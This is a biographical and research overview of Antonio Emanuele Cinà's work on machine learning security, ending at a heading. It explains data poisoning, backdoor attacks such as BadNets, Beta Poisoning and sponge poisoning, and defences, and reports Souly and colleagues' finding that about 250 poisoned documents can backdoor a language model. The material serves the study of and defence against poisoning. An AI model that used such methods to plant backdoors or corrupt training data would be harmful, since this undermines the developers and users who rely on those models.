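# Antonio Emanuele Cinà: career and research in machine learning security

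## Career from Venice to Genoa

Antonio Emanuele Cinà is an Italian computer scientist at the University of Genoa who works on the security of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples. His main subject is data poisoning, which is tampering with a model's training data or training process so that the model misbehaves. He studied at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, where he completed a doctorate on poisoning in January 2023. From 2021 he also worked with a research group at the University of Cagliari. He moved to Genoa in mid-2023 after five months at a research centre in Germany.

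The wider field is adversarial machine learning, which studies how people can deliberately make learning systems fail and how to prevent it. Cinà's doctoral thesis, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning* (2023), traces the problem to the assumptions behind most learning algorithms that the training data resemble the data the model will later process and that any noise in the data is random. These assumptions helped researchers design good models, but they don't account for someone choosing the data to do harm.

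The usual example is a spam filter, which learns from emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. In an evasion attack, the spammer leaves the filter alone and alters the message, for instance by adding words common in honest mail, so that the filter lets it through. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed in 2005 that this works. Researchers call the altered message an adversarial example. In a poisoning attack, the attacker slips misleading messages into the emails from which the filter learns, so that the finished filter makes more mistakes and lets more spam through. A backdoor is a subtler form of poisoning in which the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen.

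An attack on availability makes the system less useful to everyone, as with the poisoned filter. An attack on integrity leads the model to make a particular mistake, as with the doctored email. An attack on confidentiality extracts information, such as hospital records in the training data or the workings of a competitor's model. Evasion attacks violate integrity, while researchers have studied poisoning as a way to attack all three.

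Judging an attack also requires its threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the system fully, while in a black-box attack, the attacker has only partial knowledge or can only query the system and see its answers. Black-box attacks are harder to carry out and usually closer to what real attackers face.

### Studies at Ca' Foscari

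Most of the dates below come from a curriculum vitae that Cinà wrote in 2023. He received his bachelor's degree in computer science in July 2017. For his thesis, he worked with his supervisor, Andrea Marin, and the Venetian transport company ACTV to add models of urban mobility and customer satisfaction to an application for evaluating public transport in the provinces of Padua, Treviso and Venice. He also worked as a web developer until the end of 2018.

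Cinà began working on security during his master's degree, which he completed on 10 July 2019 under Marcello Pelillo, a professor at Ca' Foscari. His thesis, *On the Robustness of Clustering Algorithms to Adversarial Attacks*, examined how well algorithms that group unlabelled data by similarity hold up when a malicious user perturbs the data. It also examined the related task of dividing an image into regions. Researchers had concentrated on supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, and only a few papers had dealt with attacks on clustering.

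He began the doctorate on 1 September 2019 with a Ca' Foscari scholarship and received it with honours on 27 January 2023. Pelillo again supervised him, with Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari as co-supervisor. The examiners were Pavel Laskov, Peter Mueller and Sebastiano Vascon. His thesis is titled *Vulnerability of Machine Learning: A Study on Poisoning Attacks*.

Cinà starts from a complaint about the literature, which he found chaotic. Researchers were comparing attacks that had different goals and rested on different assumptions, so the comparisons were often unfair. The thesis takes up five technical questions:

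1. How can researchers categorize poisoning attacks? The aim was a framework that sorts attacks by strategy and by what the attacker knows and can do.
2. Can poisoning attacks scale? An attack scales if its running time stays manageable as the target model grows more complex. Many attacks require bilevel optimization, in which one optimization problem contains another: the attacker picks the poison data while predicting how the victim will train on it. That is slow, and it stands in the way of a benchmark, since a benchmark has to run a whole series of attacks on models of different sizes.
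3. Which factors decide whether a backdoor attack succeeds? Earlier work had mostly asked this about attacks that lower overall accuracy or that aim at a few chosen inputs. An answer for backdoors might help people to design defences.
4. Can poisoning make a model use more energy and respond more slowly? Ilia Shumailov and colleagues had introduced "sponge examples", inputs that drain a system's battery and delay its answers. Their attacker has to keep sending such inputs to a finished model, and a defender who monitors queries could block them. Cinà asked whether an attacker could build the effect in during training instead, an attack now known as sponge poisoning, which leaves the model accurate but raises the energy and time it needs per prediction.
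5. Can an attacker poison a clustering algorithm while knowing little about it? Most earlier attacks assumed that the attacker knew both the data and the algorithm perfectly. Cinà allowed the attacker only to query the algorithm, which took him back to the subject of his master's thesis.

A sixth question, about the challenges that remain open, fills the last chapter.

The thesis draws on six co-authored papers. Cinà is the first author of each, which suggests that he led the work, but an author list does not show who had the idea, ran the experiments or wrote the text. Curricula and university pages are good evidence for posts and dates, but provide almost none for the division of labour. The thesis does explain how the work was divided for one paper, the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, which Cinà describes as an equal effort with Kathrin Grosse. He developed the threat models and the categories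 of attack, Grosse worked mainly on the defences, and together they matched defences to the attacks they might prevent.

During his doctorate he also did other research at the European Centre for Living Technology in Venice. From September to November 2020 he worked there on a European Space Agency project, reviewing and comparing methods for detecting anomalies in signals. From January 2021 to December 2022 he held a research grant under REXlearn ("Reliable and Explainable Adversarial Machine Learning"), a project funded by the Italian research ministry. Pelillo was responsible for the grant, and Vascon, later one of the examiners, was co-tutor. The grant's stated topic was defence against evasion attacks, so his work in these years was somewhat broader than his thesis title suggests.

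In July 2022 he spoke about poisoning at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts computer science seminars, at a meeting on the security of machine learning. He later shared the authorship of the seminar report with Biggio, Laskov, Nicholas Carlini and Konrad Rieck. (The curriculum has him at Dagstuhl from 15 to 22 July but dates his talk there to 12 July, so its dates are perhaps safer to the month than to the day.)

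### The link with Cagliari

In January 2021, while a doctoral student at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, Cinà began taking part in research at the Pattern Recognition and Applications Laboratory (PRALab) at the University of Cagliari. He spent November 2021 there as a visiting student, working on the reliability of models whose data an attacker has altered.

Cinà worked closely with the Cagliari team, who specialised in attacks. Biggio, PRALab researcher Ambra Demontis and the laboratory's founding director, Fabio Roli, coauthored five of the six papers in his thesis. He wrote the sixth, on clustering, with Pelillo and Alessandro Torcinovich. In the thesis, Cinà credits Biggio and the Cagliari team with much of what he knows about adversarial machine learning, and he also names Demontis as a guide. Pelillo gave him his first research topic and supervised him from the master's degree onwards.

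PRALab's researchers helped to establish the method that much of the field still uses. By Biggio's own account, the team was the first to formalize attacks on machine learning as optimization problems, with a gradient-based poisoning attack in 2012 and a gradient-based evasion attack in 2013. A gradient gives the direction in which a quantity, here the model's error, rises fastest. Training uses it to adjust the model's parameters so that the error falls. An attacker can use it to find changes to the data that raise the error, without trying changes at random. "Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines", the 2012 paper, received the International Conference on Machine Learning's Test of Time Award in 2022.

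### Saarbrücken, then Genoa

On 1 February 2023, five days after his doctorate, Cinà started as a postdoctoral researcher at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken. He joined Lea Schönherr's group, which works on detecting threats and defending against them. Cinà describes the aim of his work there as models that stay robust to both natural and adversarial changes in data. He and Schönherr submitted a paper with three colleagues, on stealing with uncertainty quantification models, to a workshop that year. His contract was for two years, but he left on 30 June, after five months.

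He says he began at Genoa the next day, 1 July 2023. A later biographical note gives a June start, but that would overlap with his CISPA post, so the July date fits the chronology better.

Cinà already had ties to Genoa, and his move there kept him among many of the same collaborators. He had given an invited talk on poisoning at the university in October 2022, and Roli had a post there by the time Cinà arrived. *Cybersecurity and AI*, an overview of PRALab's research by Pintor, Orrú and colleagues, gives Roli's affiliation as Genoa and those of Biggio and Demontis as Cagliari. The two universities also run a joint laboratory, sAIfer Lab, which combines PRALab with Genoa's SmartLab. Its staff list puts Cinà in SmartLab, under both AI security and AI for industry, and Roli in both groups. The list also includes Dario Lazzaro, a doctoral student whose master's thesis in Venice Cinà had co-supervised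 with Pelillo.

The Genoa post is an RTDa, a fixed-term university research position usually translated as "assistant professor" in English biographies. Italy changed the rules for such researchers in 2022, but universities could still advertise RTDa posts tied to the national recovery plan, which is financed by European recovery funds, for another 36 months. In 2023 the University of Genoa advertised 18 of these posts. One, in the department of informatics, bioengineering, robotics and systems engineering (DIBRIS), was for research on trustworthy artificial intelligence in logistics and freight transport, including robustness and explainability. Cinà's CV mentions a recovery-plan project on freight and logistics under Luca Oneto, a professor at Genoa, so this was quite possibly his post, but the call was published before the selection and doesn't include the winner's name.

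His department, DIBRIS, lists him as a fixed-term university researcher for the academic year 2025–26, teaching Digital Systems Design to computer engineering undergraduates. The year before, he also taught Business Analytics on the master's course in management engineering.

What happened next is less certain. Università di Genova's 2024 rules for fixed-term researchers (*Regolamento per la disciplina dei ricercatori a tempo determinato*) set RTDa contracts at three years and allow one two-year extension if the university assesses the researcher's work favourably. His initial three years, from 1 July 2023, ran to the end of June 2026, and an extension would take him to mid-2028.

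The latest confirmation of Cinà's post is a short biography in *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics*, a review from October 2026 (Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues, 2026), which still lists him as an assistant professor at Genoa. This would fit an extension, though authors do not always update such biographies. The same paper lists Giovanni Scodeller both as a doctoral student at Genoa and as holding a doctorate from 2023.

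## What his reviews of data poisoning concluded

Cinà and his co-authors wrote two reviews of data poisoning in 2022, one for specialists and one for a wider technical readership. The longer one, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* by Cinà, Grosse and eight colleagues (2022), covers more than 100 papers from 15 years of research. It sorts about 45 attacks and more than 70 defences, and shows which defences researchers have tried against which attacks. It concentrates on image classifiers, where researchers had done most of the work. ACM Computing Surveys published it in 2023.

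The shorter review is *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), which appeared in the magazine IEEE Computer in 2024. They answer no to the question in its subtitle, "Are We There Yet?"

### Sorting the attacks

The survey begins with three settings in which an attacker can interfere with training. In training from scratch, the user trains a new model on data collected from outside sources, where an attacker can plant bad examples. In fine-tuning, the user downloads a trained model and adapts it with a smaller set of collected data, which the attacker can also tamper with. In the setting called model training, the user has too little computing power and hands the data to an outside company, which returns a finished model. The attacker is then the company itself or someone who intercepts the exchange. The user never sees the data actually used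 to train the model, but can still test its accuracy on data held back for testing.

Cinà and colleagues describe the attacker using a framework adapted from Luis Muñoz-González and colleagues. The attacker's goal includes the kind of harm (to integrity, availability or privacy), the inputs it should affect and the mistake it should produce, which may be any wrong answer or a specific one.

An attacker may know the training data, the model and the exact inputs that the model will later classify. Cinà and colleagues found that some attacks depend on knowing those exact inputs, an assumption that earlier authors had not spelled out. An attacker who tunes the poison to one photograph of a stop sign may fail when a car's camera takes a slightly different picture.

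Capability covers how much of the training data the attacker can change, and how. In label flipping, the attacker gives some images wrong labels without changing the images themselves. In a clean-label attack, the attacker keeps the labels correct and alters the images too slightly for a person checking them to notice.

The authors then divide poisoning into three kinds, which they illustrate with a program that reads road signs:

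- Indiscriminate poisoning makes the program worse in general, so that it mistakes ordinary stop signs for speed limits.
- Targeted poisoning makes it misread one or a few stop signs that the attacker has chosen in advance. It reads the others correctly.
- Backdoor poisoning makes it misread any stop sign that carries the trigger, such as a sticker. The attacker has to act twice, first on the training data and later on the sign.

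The attacker's goal also limits where an attack can work. A dishonest training company would gain little from indiscriminate poisoning, since the customer would notice the poor accuracy and reject the model. Cinà's sponge poisoning avoids this problem because the model stays accurate.

### BadNets, step by step

BadNets, which Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg described in 2017, was the first backdoor attack of this type. In the survey's terms, it works as follows:

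1. The setting is model training. The victim sends pictures of road signs to an outside company, and the company is the attacker.
2. The goal is to violate integrity. The model should read ordinary signs correctly but take a stop sign with a yellow sticker for a speed limit.
3. The attacker has the training data and builds the model, so this is a white-box attack. But the attacker doesn't need to know which stop signs the model will meet later, because the sticker should work on any of them.
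4. The attacker adds the sticker to a small random share of the training images and changes their labels to "speed limit". The labels are now wrong, so this is not a clean-label attack. Later, someone has to put a sticker on a real sign.
5. The sticker is a patch trigger, a fixed pattern that covers a small part of the image. The attacker picks it in advance and has no optimization problem to solve, which makes the attack cheap.

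The victim can also use this classification to work out which defences are left. Cleaning the training data is little help when the attacker decides what goes into training, and the victim can't change a training procedure that someone else is running, so the victim has to examine the returned model or screen the images that go into it. If the company offers the model only as an online service, the victim may be unable to repair it even after finding the backdoor.

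### Six families of defence

| Family | What the defender does | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data sanitization | Removes suspicious examples before training | The training data |
| Robust training | Changes the training procedure to limit the influence of bad examples | The training data and control of training |
| Model inspection | Checks a trained model for signs of a backdoor | Varies by method |
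| Model sanitization | Retrains or prunes a compromised model | Usually the ability to change the model |
| Trigger reconstruction | Works out from the model what the trigger looks like | Varies by method, often some clean data |
| Test data sanitization | Filters or cleans inputs as they arrive | Sometimes only the ability to query the model |

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for reconstructing triggers, shows how attackers and defenders respond to each other. Suppose a model classifies any dog with a yellow sticker as a parrot. The defender searches for the change that would make the model classify pictures of dogs as parrots. In a normal model, that change is scattered over almost the whole picture, but in a backdoored model the search will probably find the sticker. An attacker who knows about Neural Cleanse can make the trigger harder to reconstruct by adding correctly labeled training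 images that contain the sticker.

When Cinà and colleagues matched defences to attacks, they found very uneven coverage. Researchers had tested around fifty defences against patch triggers, but only eleven against triggers that look natural in the picture, such as sunglasses or a smile. They had tested only about a sixth of the defences against more than one kind of trigger. Nobody had tested a defence against indiscriminate clean-label attacks that use bilevel optimization.

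Cinà and his co-authors also looked for adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the poison to get past it, but they list only four papers. Three of these dealt with backdoors, and all three broke Neural Cleanse, so researchers knew much more about the weaknesses of this one popular defence than about those of most others.

### Why the answer was no

In the magazine article, Cinà and colleagues say that research on poisoning is "still at a very early stage", and they name four obstacles.

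One problem is unrealistic threat models. Some attacks work only if the attacker controls the entire training set, which few real attackers could do. Cinà and his co-authors add in the survey that it's hardly surprising when such an attack succeeds.

Another obstacle is scale. Simple attacks such as BadNets need little computation but are easier to spot, while stealthier attacks often require bilevel optimization. According to the survey, the running time of the standard gradient-based method grows with the cube of the number of model parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies the time by eight. Deep networks have millions of parameters.

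Researchers also understand the defences poorly. Limiting how much any one example can affect training, a technique from privacy research, seems to weaken poisoning too, but few people have studied how defences against one threat change a model's exposure to others. Finally, researchers run too few tests with adaptive attacks.

Cinà and his co-authors call for more efficient attacks and better defences, because testing a defence properly requires strong attacks that can run on large models.

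Their practical advice draws on Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 principles for computer security. Access control lets only trusted people change or approve training data. Defenders can also vary when and where they collect data, which makes poisoning harder to plan. Monitoring helps them notice an attack early and find the weakness behind it. Audit trails record who handled which data, so defenders can trace poisoned data to a user and remove that user's privileges.

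This is sensible for a company that labels its own data, but it doesn't fit the article's opening example very well. In that example, a company floods people with spam that mentions a competitor, until the recipients' filters start to treat the competitor's real emails as spam. The attacker needs no special privileges, since anyone can send an email, though monitoring might still catch the flood.

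The authors link this to the EU AI Act. They say European rules require AI systems to be explainable, fair, robust and accountable, and they argue that poisoning can undermine fairness and reliability as well as accuracy. However, the document they cite for the Act is the European Commission's 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, not the Act itself. The article is therefore better read as an argument that regulators should care about training data than as an analysis of what the law requires. The authors use "human-aligned decisions" to mean decisions that meet these four principles. Neither review discusses catastrophic risks from AI.

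### Do companies fear poisoning most?

Both reviews justify studying poisoning partly on the grounds that companies fear it more than any other attack on machine learning. The main evidence comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), for which Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organizations. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person.

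The sample was small and leaned towards security. Eighteen of the organizations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten worked in cybersecurity. Most were based in the United States or Europe, and there were no startups. The interviewers went through a list of eleven attacks and asked which one would affect the organization most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and no other attack got more than four votes. (The published votes add up to 29, as do the organizations when counted by sector, so there is a small error somewhere.)

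Ten out of 28 is the largest group but well short of a majority. The claim looks stronger under Cinà's taxonomy, which treats backdoors as a kind of poisoning. Kumar and colleagues listed "backdoored ML" separately, and adding its four votes would bring the total to 14, or half.

However, the interviewers asked which attack would do the most harm, not which was most likely. Only five of the organizations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. One security analyst was far more worried about phishing and malware and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Kumar and colleagues suspect that the votes for poisoning were partly due to the fame of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned offensive language from the people who talked to it.

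A later survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), gives a better idea of how poisoning compares with other worries. Grosse and Biggio, who also worked on Cinà's reviews, helped to test the premise in this survey. Before naming any attacks, the researchers asked 139 practitioners about their most pressing security challenges. Poisoning came up seven times, evasion three times and model stealing once. Ordinary security problems, such as access control, came up 35 times.

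Few participants had seen an attack. Grosse and colleagues counted two reports of poisoning and three of evasion, and participants doubted that two of the evasion cases were deliberate. In the more detailed poisoning report, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work, an attack that required no optimization. The most common reason for calling poisoning irrelevant, mentioned 14 times, was that outsiders couldn't reach the training data.

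The level of concern also seems to depend on who is asked. Grosse and colleagues found that people who knew more about adversarial machine learning tended to worry more about individual attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that concern was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. It surveyed only 12 professionals, too few to settle the question, but the pattern suggests that the many cybersecurity organizations in the Microsoft sample may have raised the level of concern. Poisoning may well be the attack on machine learning that practitioners name most often, but most of them are concerned with more ordinary problems.

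### How much poison does a large model need?

Cinà drew on both reviews in his July 2022 Dagstuhl talk, "Where ML Security Is Broken and How to Fix It Episode I: Poisoning Attacks". That October he spoke about poisoning at the University of Siena and about AI in industry to a business association in Treviso.

Dagstuhl's *Security of Machine Learning* (2022) lists among the seminar's results a paper that bears directly on whether poisoning is realistic. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in it that attackers could poison the huge datasets that developers gather from the web. They estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, a common source of training data for language models.

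The remaining question was how much poison an attacker would need. Researchers had usually answered with a percentage of the training data, and Cinà and colleagues did the same. In their survey, a "small" amount means up to 10%. For a large language model, even 0.1% is a lot of text. The largest model in the experiments below was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and 0.1% of that equals about 155,000 of the poisoned documents used in those experiments.

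Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs far less. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and a few hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise.

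The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. It worked in the largest model even though that model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data.

The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Whether this worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

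These results partly address the complaint about unrealistic threat models. One person could plausibly write 250 web pages, so a backdoor attack doesn't require control of a large share of the data. But Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them past any filters the developer uses.

The experiments also resolve part of the worry about scale, since the attacker has no optimization problem to solve and a bigger model doesn't require more poison. But pages of gibberish are conspicuous, and the experiments don't show whether an attacker could hide the poison with as little effort. The survey left open whether indiscriminate poisoning can seriously damage deep networks, and the experiments don't settle that either, because the poisoned models behaved normally when the trigger was absent.

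The concern about defences becomes more pressing because a defender now has to find a few hundred documents among many millions, and a test that assumes the attacker controls 1% of the data may miss the attacks that matter most. A second backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean data gradually weakened it, but the rate varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant, and earlier studies had given no clear answer.

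Access control is also less useful for a developer training on a web-scale dataset than for a company with its own labelled images, because the developer can't decide who writes the web pages. The remaining defences are filtering the text before training and looking for backdoors afterwards, and Souly and colleagues call for more research on both.

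## Experiments on corrupted training data

Besides reviewing the field, Cinà and his co-authors ran experiments in which they corrupted a model's training and measured the effect. Journal versions of the backdoor and sponge papers were published in 2025, but the figures below are from the preprints.

Most of the experiments use public image collections. The two that recur are MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and ships.

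### A shortcut for poisoning linear classifiers

Suppose an attacker wants to make a model worse in general by adding one poisoned example, x, to its training data. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, write the attacker's task as a bilevel problem, which in simplified notation is:

Choose x to maximize Loss(V, θ\*),
where θ\* is the θ that minimizes TrainingLoss(D ∪ {x}, θ).

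D is the clean training data, θ stands for the model's parameters, and V is a separate set of clean examples on which the attacker measures the damage. The second line describes the victim's training, which finds the parameters that best fit the data, including the poison. In the first line, the attacker looks for the x that makes those parameters perform worst on V. The attacker must also keep x within limits, such as a pixel's valid brightness range.

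This is slow because every change to x changes the trained model. The attacker has to retrain the model after each small adjustment to see whether it helped, and repeat this process for each poisoned example. Computing the best adjustment exactly also requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per model parameter, which causes the cubic running time that the survey describes.

The hammer in the title is bilevel optimization, and the nut is a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight line or, in more dimensions, a flat surface. Cinà and his co-authors dropped the inner problem. Their method places poisoned examples where genuine examples of one class are most concentrated and gives them the other class's label, so that no straight line can separate the two classes. The attacker has to estimate where the examples are concentrated but doesn't have to retrain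 the classifier, and can use similar data instead of the victim's training data.

They also build each poisoned image as a weighted mixture of real ones, so the search adjusts only 15 weights instead of 784 pixels for an MNIST image, and 30 weights instead of 3,072 values for a CIFAR-10 image. The method became known as Beta Poisoning, after the symbol for these weights.

The authors call the idea counter-intuitive. In a two-dimensional example, the bilevel solution lies far out in a corner, nowhere near the spot that their method picks. It still worked about as well in their tests, which used two kinds of linear classifier, support vector machines and logistic regression, on pairs of classes such as 4 and 0 or frogs and ships. Accuracy fell roughly as far as it did under the bilevel attacks, and sometimes further when the classifier was only weakly regularized. (Regularization is a penalty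 during training that keeps a model simple.)

The new method was much faster than the bilevel attack. On MNIST, it generated 100 poisoned examples in about 11 seconds, while the bilevel attack took two to three minutes against support vector machines and four to eight minutes against logistic regression. On CIFAR-10 with logistic regression, the new method took less than nine seconds and the bilevel attack took between 1.8 and 4.9 hours. The bilevel attack used against support vector machines was Biggio's own, from 2012.

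These were easy targets, though. The training sets had 300 or 400 clean images, and the timings are for a set in which one-fifth of the images were poisoned, twice the share described as small in Cinà's later survey. The authors left non-linear models to future work.

The poisoned examples are also easy to find. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) noticed in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* that these examples lie very close to one another and near the average of the class they imitate. Both properties follow from the shortcut, since mixing typical examples and aiming for the most crowded region produces near-duplicates.

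They built four defences on this. One flags any example that is unusually close to its neighbours, and another flags any that is too close to the average of the opposite class. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, both detected every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. A third, which groups examples by their distance from that average, did almost as well. The fourth compares the labels of near and more distant neighbours, and on MNIST nearly half of the examples it flagged were clean.

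The perfect scores are a best case because Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the settings that gave each defence its highest accuracy. They could do this because they knew which examples were poisoned, which a real defender doesn't. The two best defences got worse when the distance threshold was too high or too low. Gulciftci and Gursoy also didn't test an adaptive attack that spreads the poison out, which would probably make the attack weaker or slower, but nobody knows by how much.

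### How quickly a model learns a backdoor

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, wanted to know why some models pick up a backdoor easily and others hardly at all. They borrowed the idea of a learning curve, which for people plots skill against hours of practice. In place of hours they used a weight, β, that sets how much the poisoned examples count in training. The model minimizes:

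loss on clean data + β × loss on poisoned data + regularization

At β = 0 the poisoned examples have no effect on training, and at β = 1 they count as much as clean ones. The researchers raise β step by step and measure the model's loss on test images that contain the trigger. A low loss means the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The model learns the backdoor quickly if the loss drops as soon as β rises above 0, and resists it if the loss stays high until β is close to 1.

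The slope of the curve at β = 0 gives a single number for comparing models. It is rescaled so that 0 means the model isn't learning the backdoor and 1 means it learns the backdoor almost at once. For simple models, the slope can be calculated from the clean model alone, without retraining on poisoned data for each setting.

They tested linear classifiers and a more flexible kind of support vector machine on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Models learned the backdoor faster when more of the data was poisoned and when the trigger was larger or more visible. More complex, weakly regularized models learned backdoors quickly even from little poisoned data, while simpler, strongly regularized ones generally learned them slowly.

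For these simple models, some settings keep accuracy on clean images high while the backdoor mostly fails. The authors argue that a model has to become more complex to fit the trigger as well as the original task, and that regularization prevents this. The parameters of linear classifiers grew as the model learned the backdoor, which supports this explanation. In one example, the large values appeared in the bottom right corner of the image, where the trigger was. A stronger trigger leaves fewer safe settings. The authors advise designers to regularize as much as they can and accept a small loss of accuracy.

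The results for neural networks were less reassuring. The team fine-tuned two standard image networks, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, for 10 or 50 epochs (passes through the training data). In the table, backdoor success is the share of test images containing the trigger that the network assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

| Network and training | Backdoor success, 5% poison | Clean accuracy, 5% poison | Backdoor success, 15% poison | Clean accuracy, 15% poison |
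|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 10 epochs | 42% | 95.9% | 88% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18, 50 epochs | 53% | 97.4% | 89% | 97.2% |
| ResNet50, 10 epochs | 72% | 97.8% | 94% | 98.3% |
| ResNet50, 50 epochs | 81% | 98.8% | 95% | 98.9% |

The larger network and the longer training both made the backdoor more effective, as the theory predicts. But they also made the network more accurate at its intended task, so a designer would have to give up some accuracy to make it safer. Even in the most resistant network, the trigger worked 42% of the time. Two networks are too few to establish that larger ones are generally more vulnerable.

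The slope is less informative for networks too. The exact calculation is unstable for them, so the authors estimated the slope by training with a small amount of weight on the poison. With the smallest step, ResNet18 after 10 epochs scored 0.9955 with both 5% and 15% poison, although the backdoor was twice as successful with 15%. Larger steps separate the scores slightly, but the largest involves training on the poison at full weight, which the method was meant to avoid.

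The experiments can't separate the effect of the percentage of poisoned data from the effect of the number of poisoned examples, because the amount of clean data stayed the same within each task and a higher percentage always meant more poisoned examples. Later work by Souly and colleagues on language models suggests that the number matters more than the percentage.

### Making a model waste energy

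Sponge poisoning exploits the way some specialised chips save energy. A neural network passes numbers, called activations, from layer to layer and multiplies them by its parameters. Many activations are exactly zero, largely because the most common activation function, ReLU, turns every negative number into zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the answer, so these chips skip those multiplications. If fewer activations are zero, the chip skips fewer multiplications, and each prediction takes more energy and possibly more time.

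In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022), Cinà, Demontis and colleagues considered an attack by an outside company hired to train a model. The company trains the model both to be accurate and to have as many non-zero activations as possible. It doesn't have to alter any images or labels.

Counting non-zero activations directly doesn't work well in training, because the count jumps from 0 to 1 and gives the algorithm no gradient to follow. The authors replaced it with a smooth count, which adds up x²/(x² + σ) over all activations x, where σ is a small positive number. For activations of 2, 0 and 0.1, with σ = 0.0001:

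- 2 contributes 4/4.0001, or almost exactly 1.
- 0 contributes 0.
- 0.1 contributes 0.01/0.0101, or about 0.99.

The total is about 1.99, and the true count is 2. If σ were 0.01, the activation of 0.1 would contribute only 0.5, and the total would be well below 2. If σ is extremely small, the smooth count changes almost as abruptly as the real one, and training again becomes less effective.

Shumailov and colleagues had instead used the size of the activations for their sponge examples. This measure increases when a 2 becomes a 4, although the chip uses no more energy. When Cinà and colleagues tried it in training, energy use hardly rose and often fell, and in one case accuracy dropped from 77% to 19%.

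With the smooth count, the attack worked on all three image datasets tested: CIFAR-10, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and celebrity faces (CelebA). The experiments used ResNet18 and VGG16, a much larger network. Each cell below gives the accuracy, followed by the energy used as a share of what the model would need on a chip that doesn't skip any operations.

| Data and network | Normal model | Sponge-poisoned | After repair |
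|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 92.3%, 0.75 | 90.9%, 0.92 | 90.4%, 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 88.0%, 0.69 | 87.9%, 0.89 | 85.5%, 0.71 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet18 | 94.7%, 0.77 | 92.9%, 0.97 | 92.7%, 0.86 |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 93.3%, 0.71 | 93.2%, 0.96 | 90.3%, 0.91 |
| Faces, ResNet18 | 76.2%, 0.67 | 78.1%, 0.98 | 78.0%, 0.56 |
| Faces, VGG16 | 77.1%, 0.63 | 79.7%, 0.98 | 78.7%, 0.56 |

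The poisoned models used between 23% and 57% more energy than normal ones. Any drop in accuracy was under two percentage points, and accuracy rose on the face images, so a customer who checks only accuracy would not notice the attack. A limit on energy use gives only partial protection, because the attacker can weaken the attack to stay under the limit and the customer doesn't know how much energy a normal model would have used.

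The attack can cancel the energy saved by skipping zeros, but it can't make the chip use more energy than one without this feature. The chip was simulated, and the preprint reports energy use without measuring the delay.

To repair a model, the owner can train it further with the energy term reversed, so that zeros are rewarded. This worked well on the faces and poorly for VGG16 on traffic signs. It also took up to 100 epochs, as many as the original training, and stopping early left a model that was less accurate or used more energy than a normal one. Someone who outsourced the training because they couldn't afford it probably can't afford this either, and the authors conclude that it's cheaper to throw the model away.

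Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested the attack on real phones in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*. They ran small networks designed for mobile devices on two chips, the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 and the older Snapdragon 845, which has less hardware for speeding up neural networks. On the newer chip, a normal model used 16% of the battery and the most strongly poisoned one used 21%. On the older chip, the differences were smaller and less consistent. Wang and colleagues suggest that more advanced accelerators may make a phone more vulnerable, which makes sense if the attack works by disabling them.

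Their other measurements make the result less certain. In the same test on the newer chip, the phone's voltage and current readings show the poisoned model drawing 12% more power. The model also finished about 9% sooner, although the attack is supposed to cause a delay. Multiplying power by time gives an energy increase of only about 2%, far below the 31% that the battery percentages imply. Phones slow down when they get hot, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The test makes an effect on real hardware plausible but doesn't reliably estimate its size.

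The reversed energy term can also make ordinary models more efficient. In the table, the repaired face models used less energy than the normal ones and were slightly more accurate. Dario Lazzaro developed this into energy-aware training in his master's thesis, which Cinà co-supervised. The developer rewards zeros from the start of training, so that the model uses less energy on hardware that skips them. If the reward is too strong, most of the network outputs zeros and accuracy collapses.

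### Corrupting clusters

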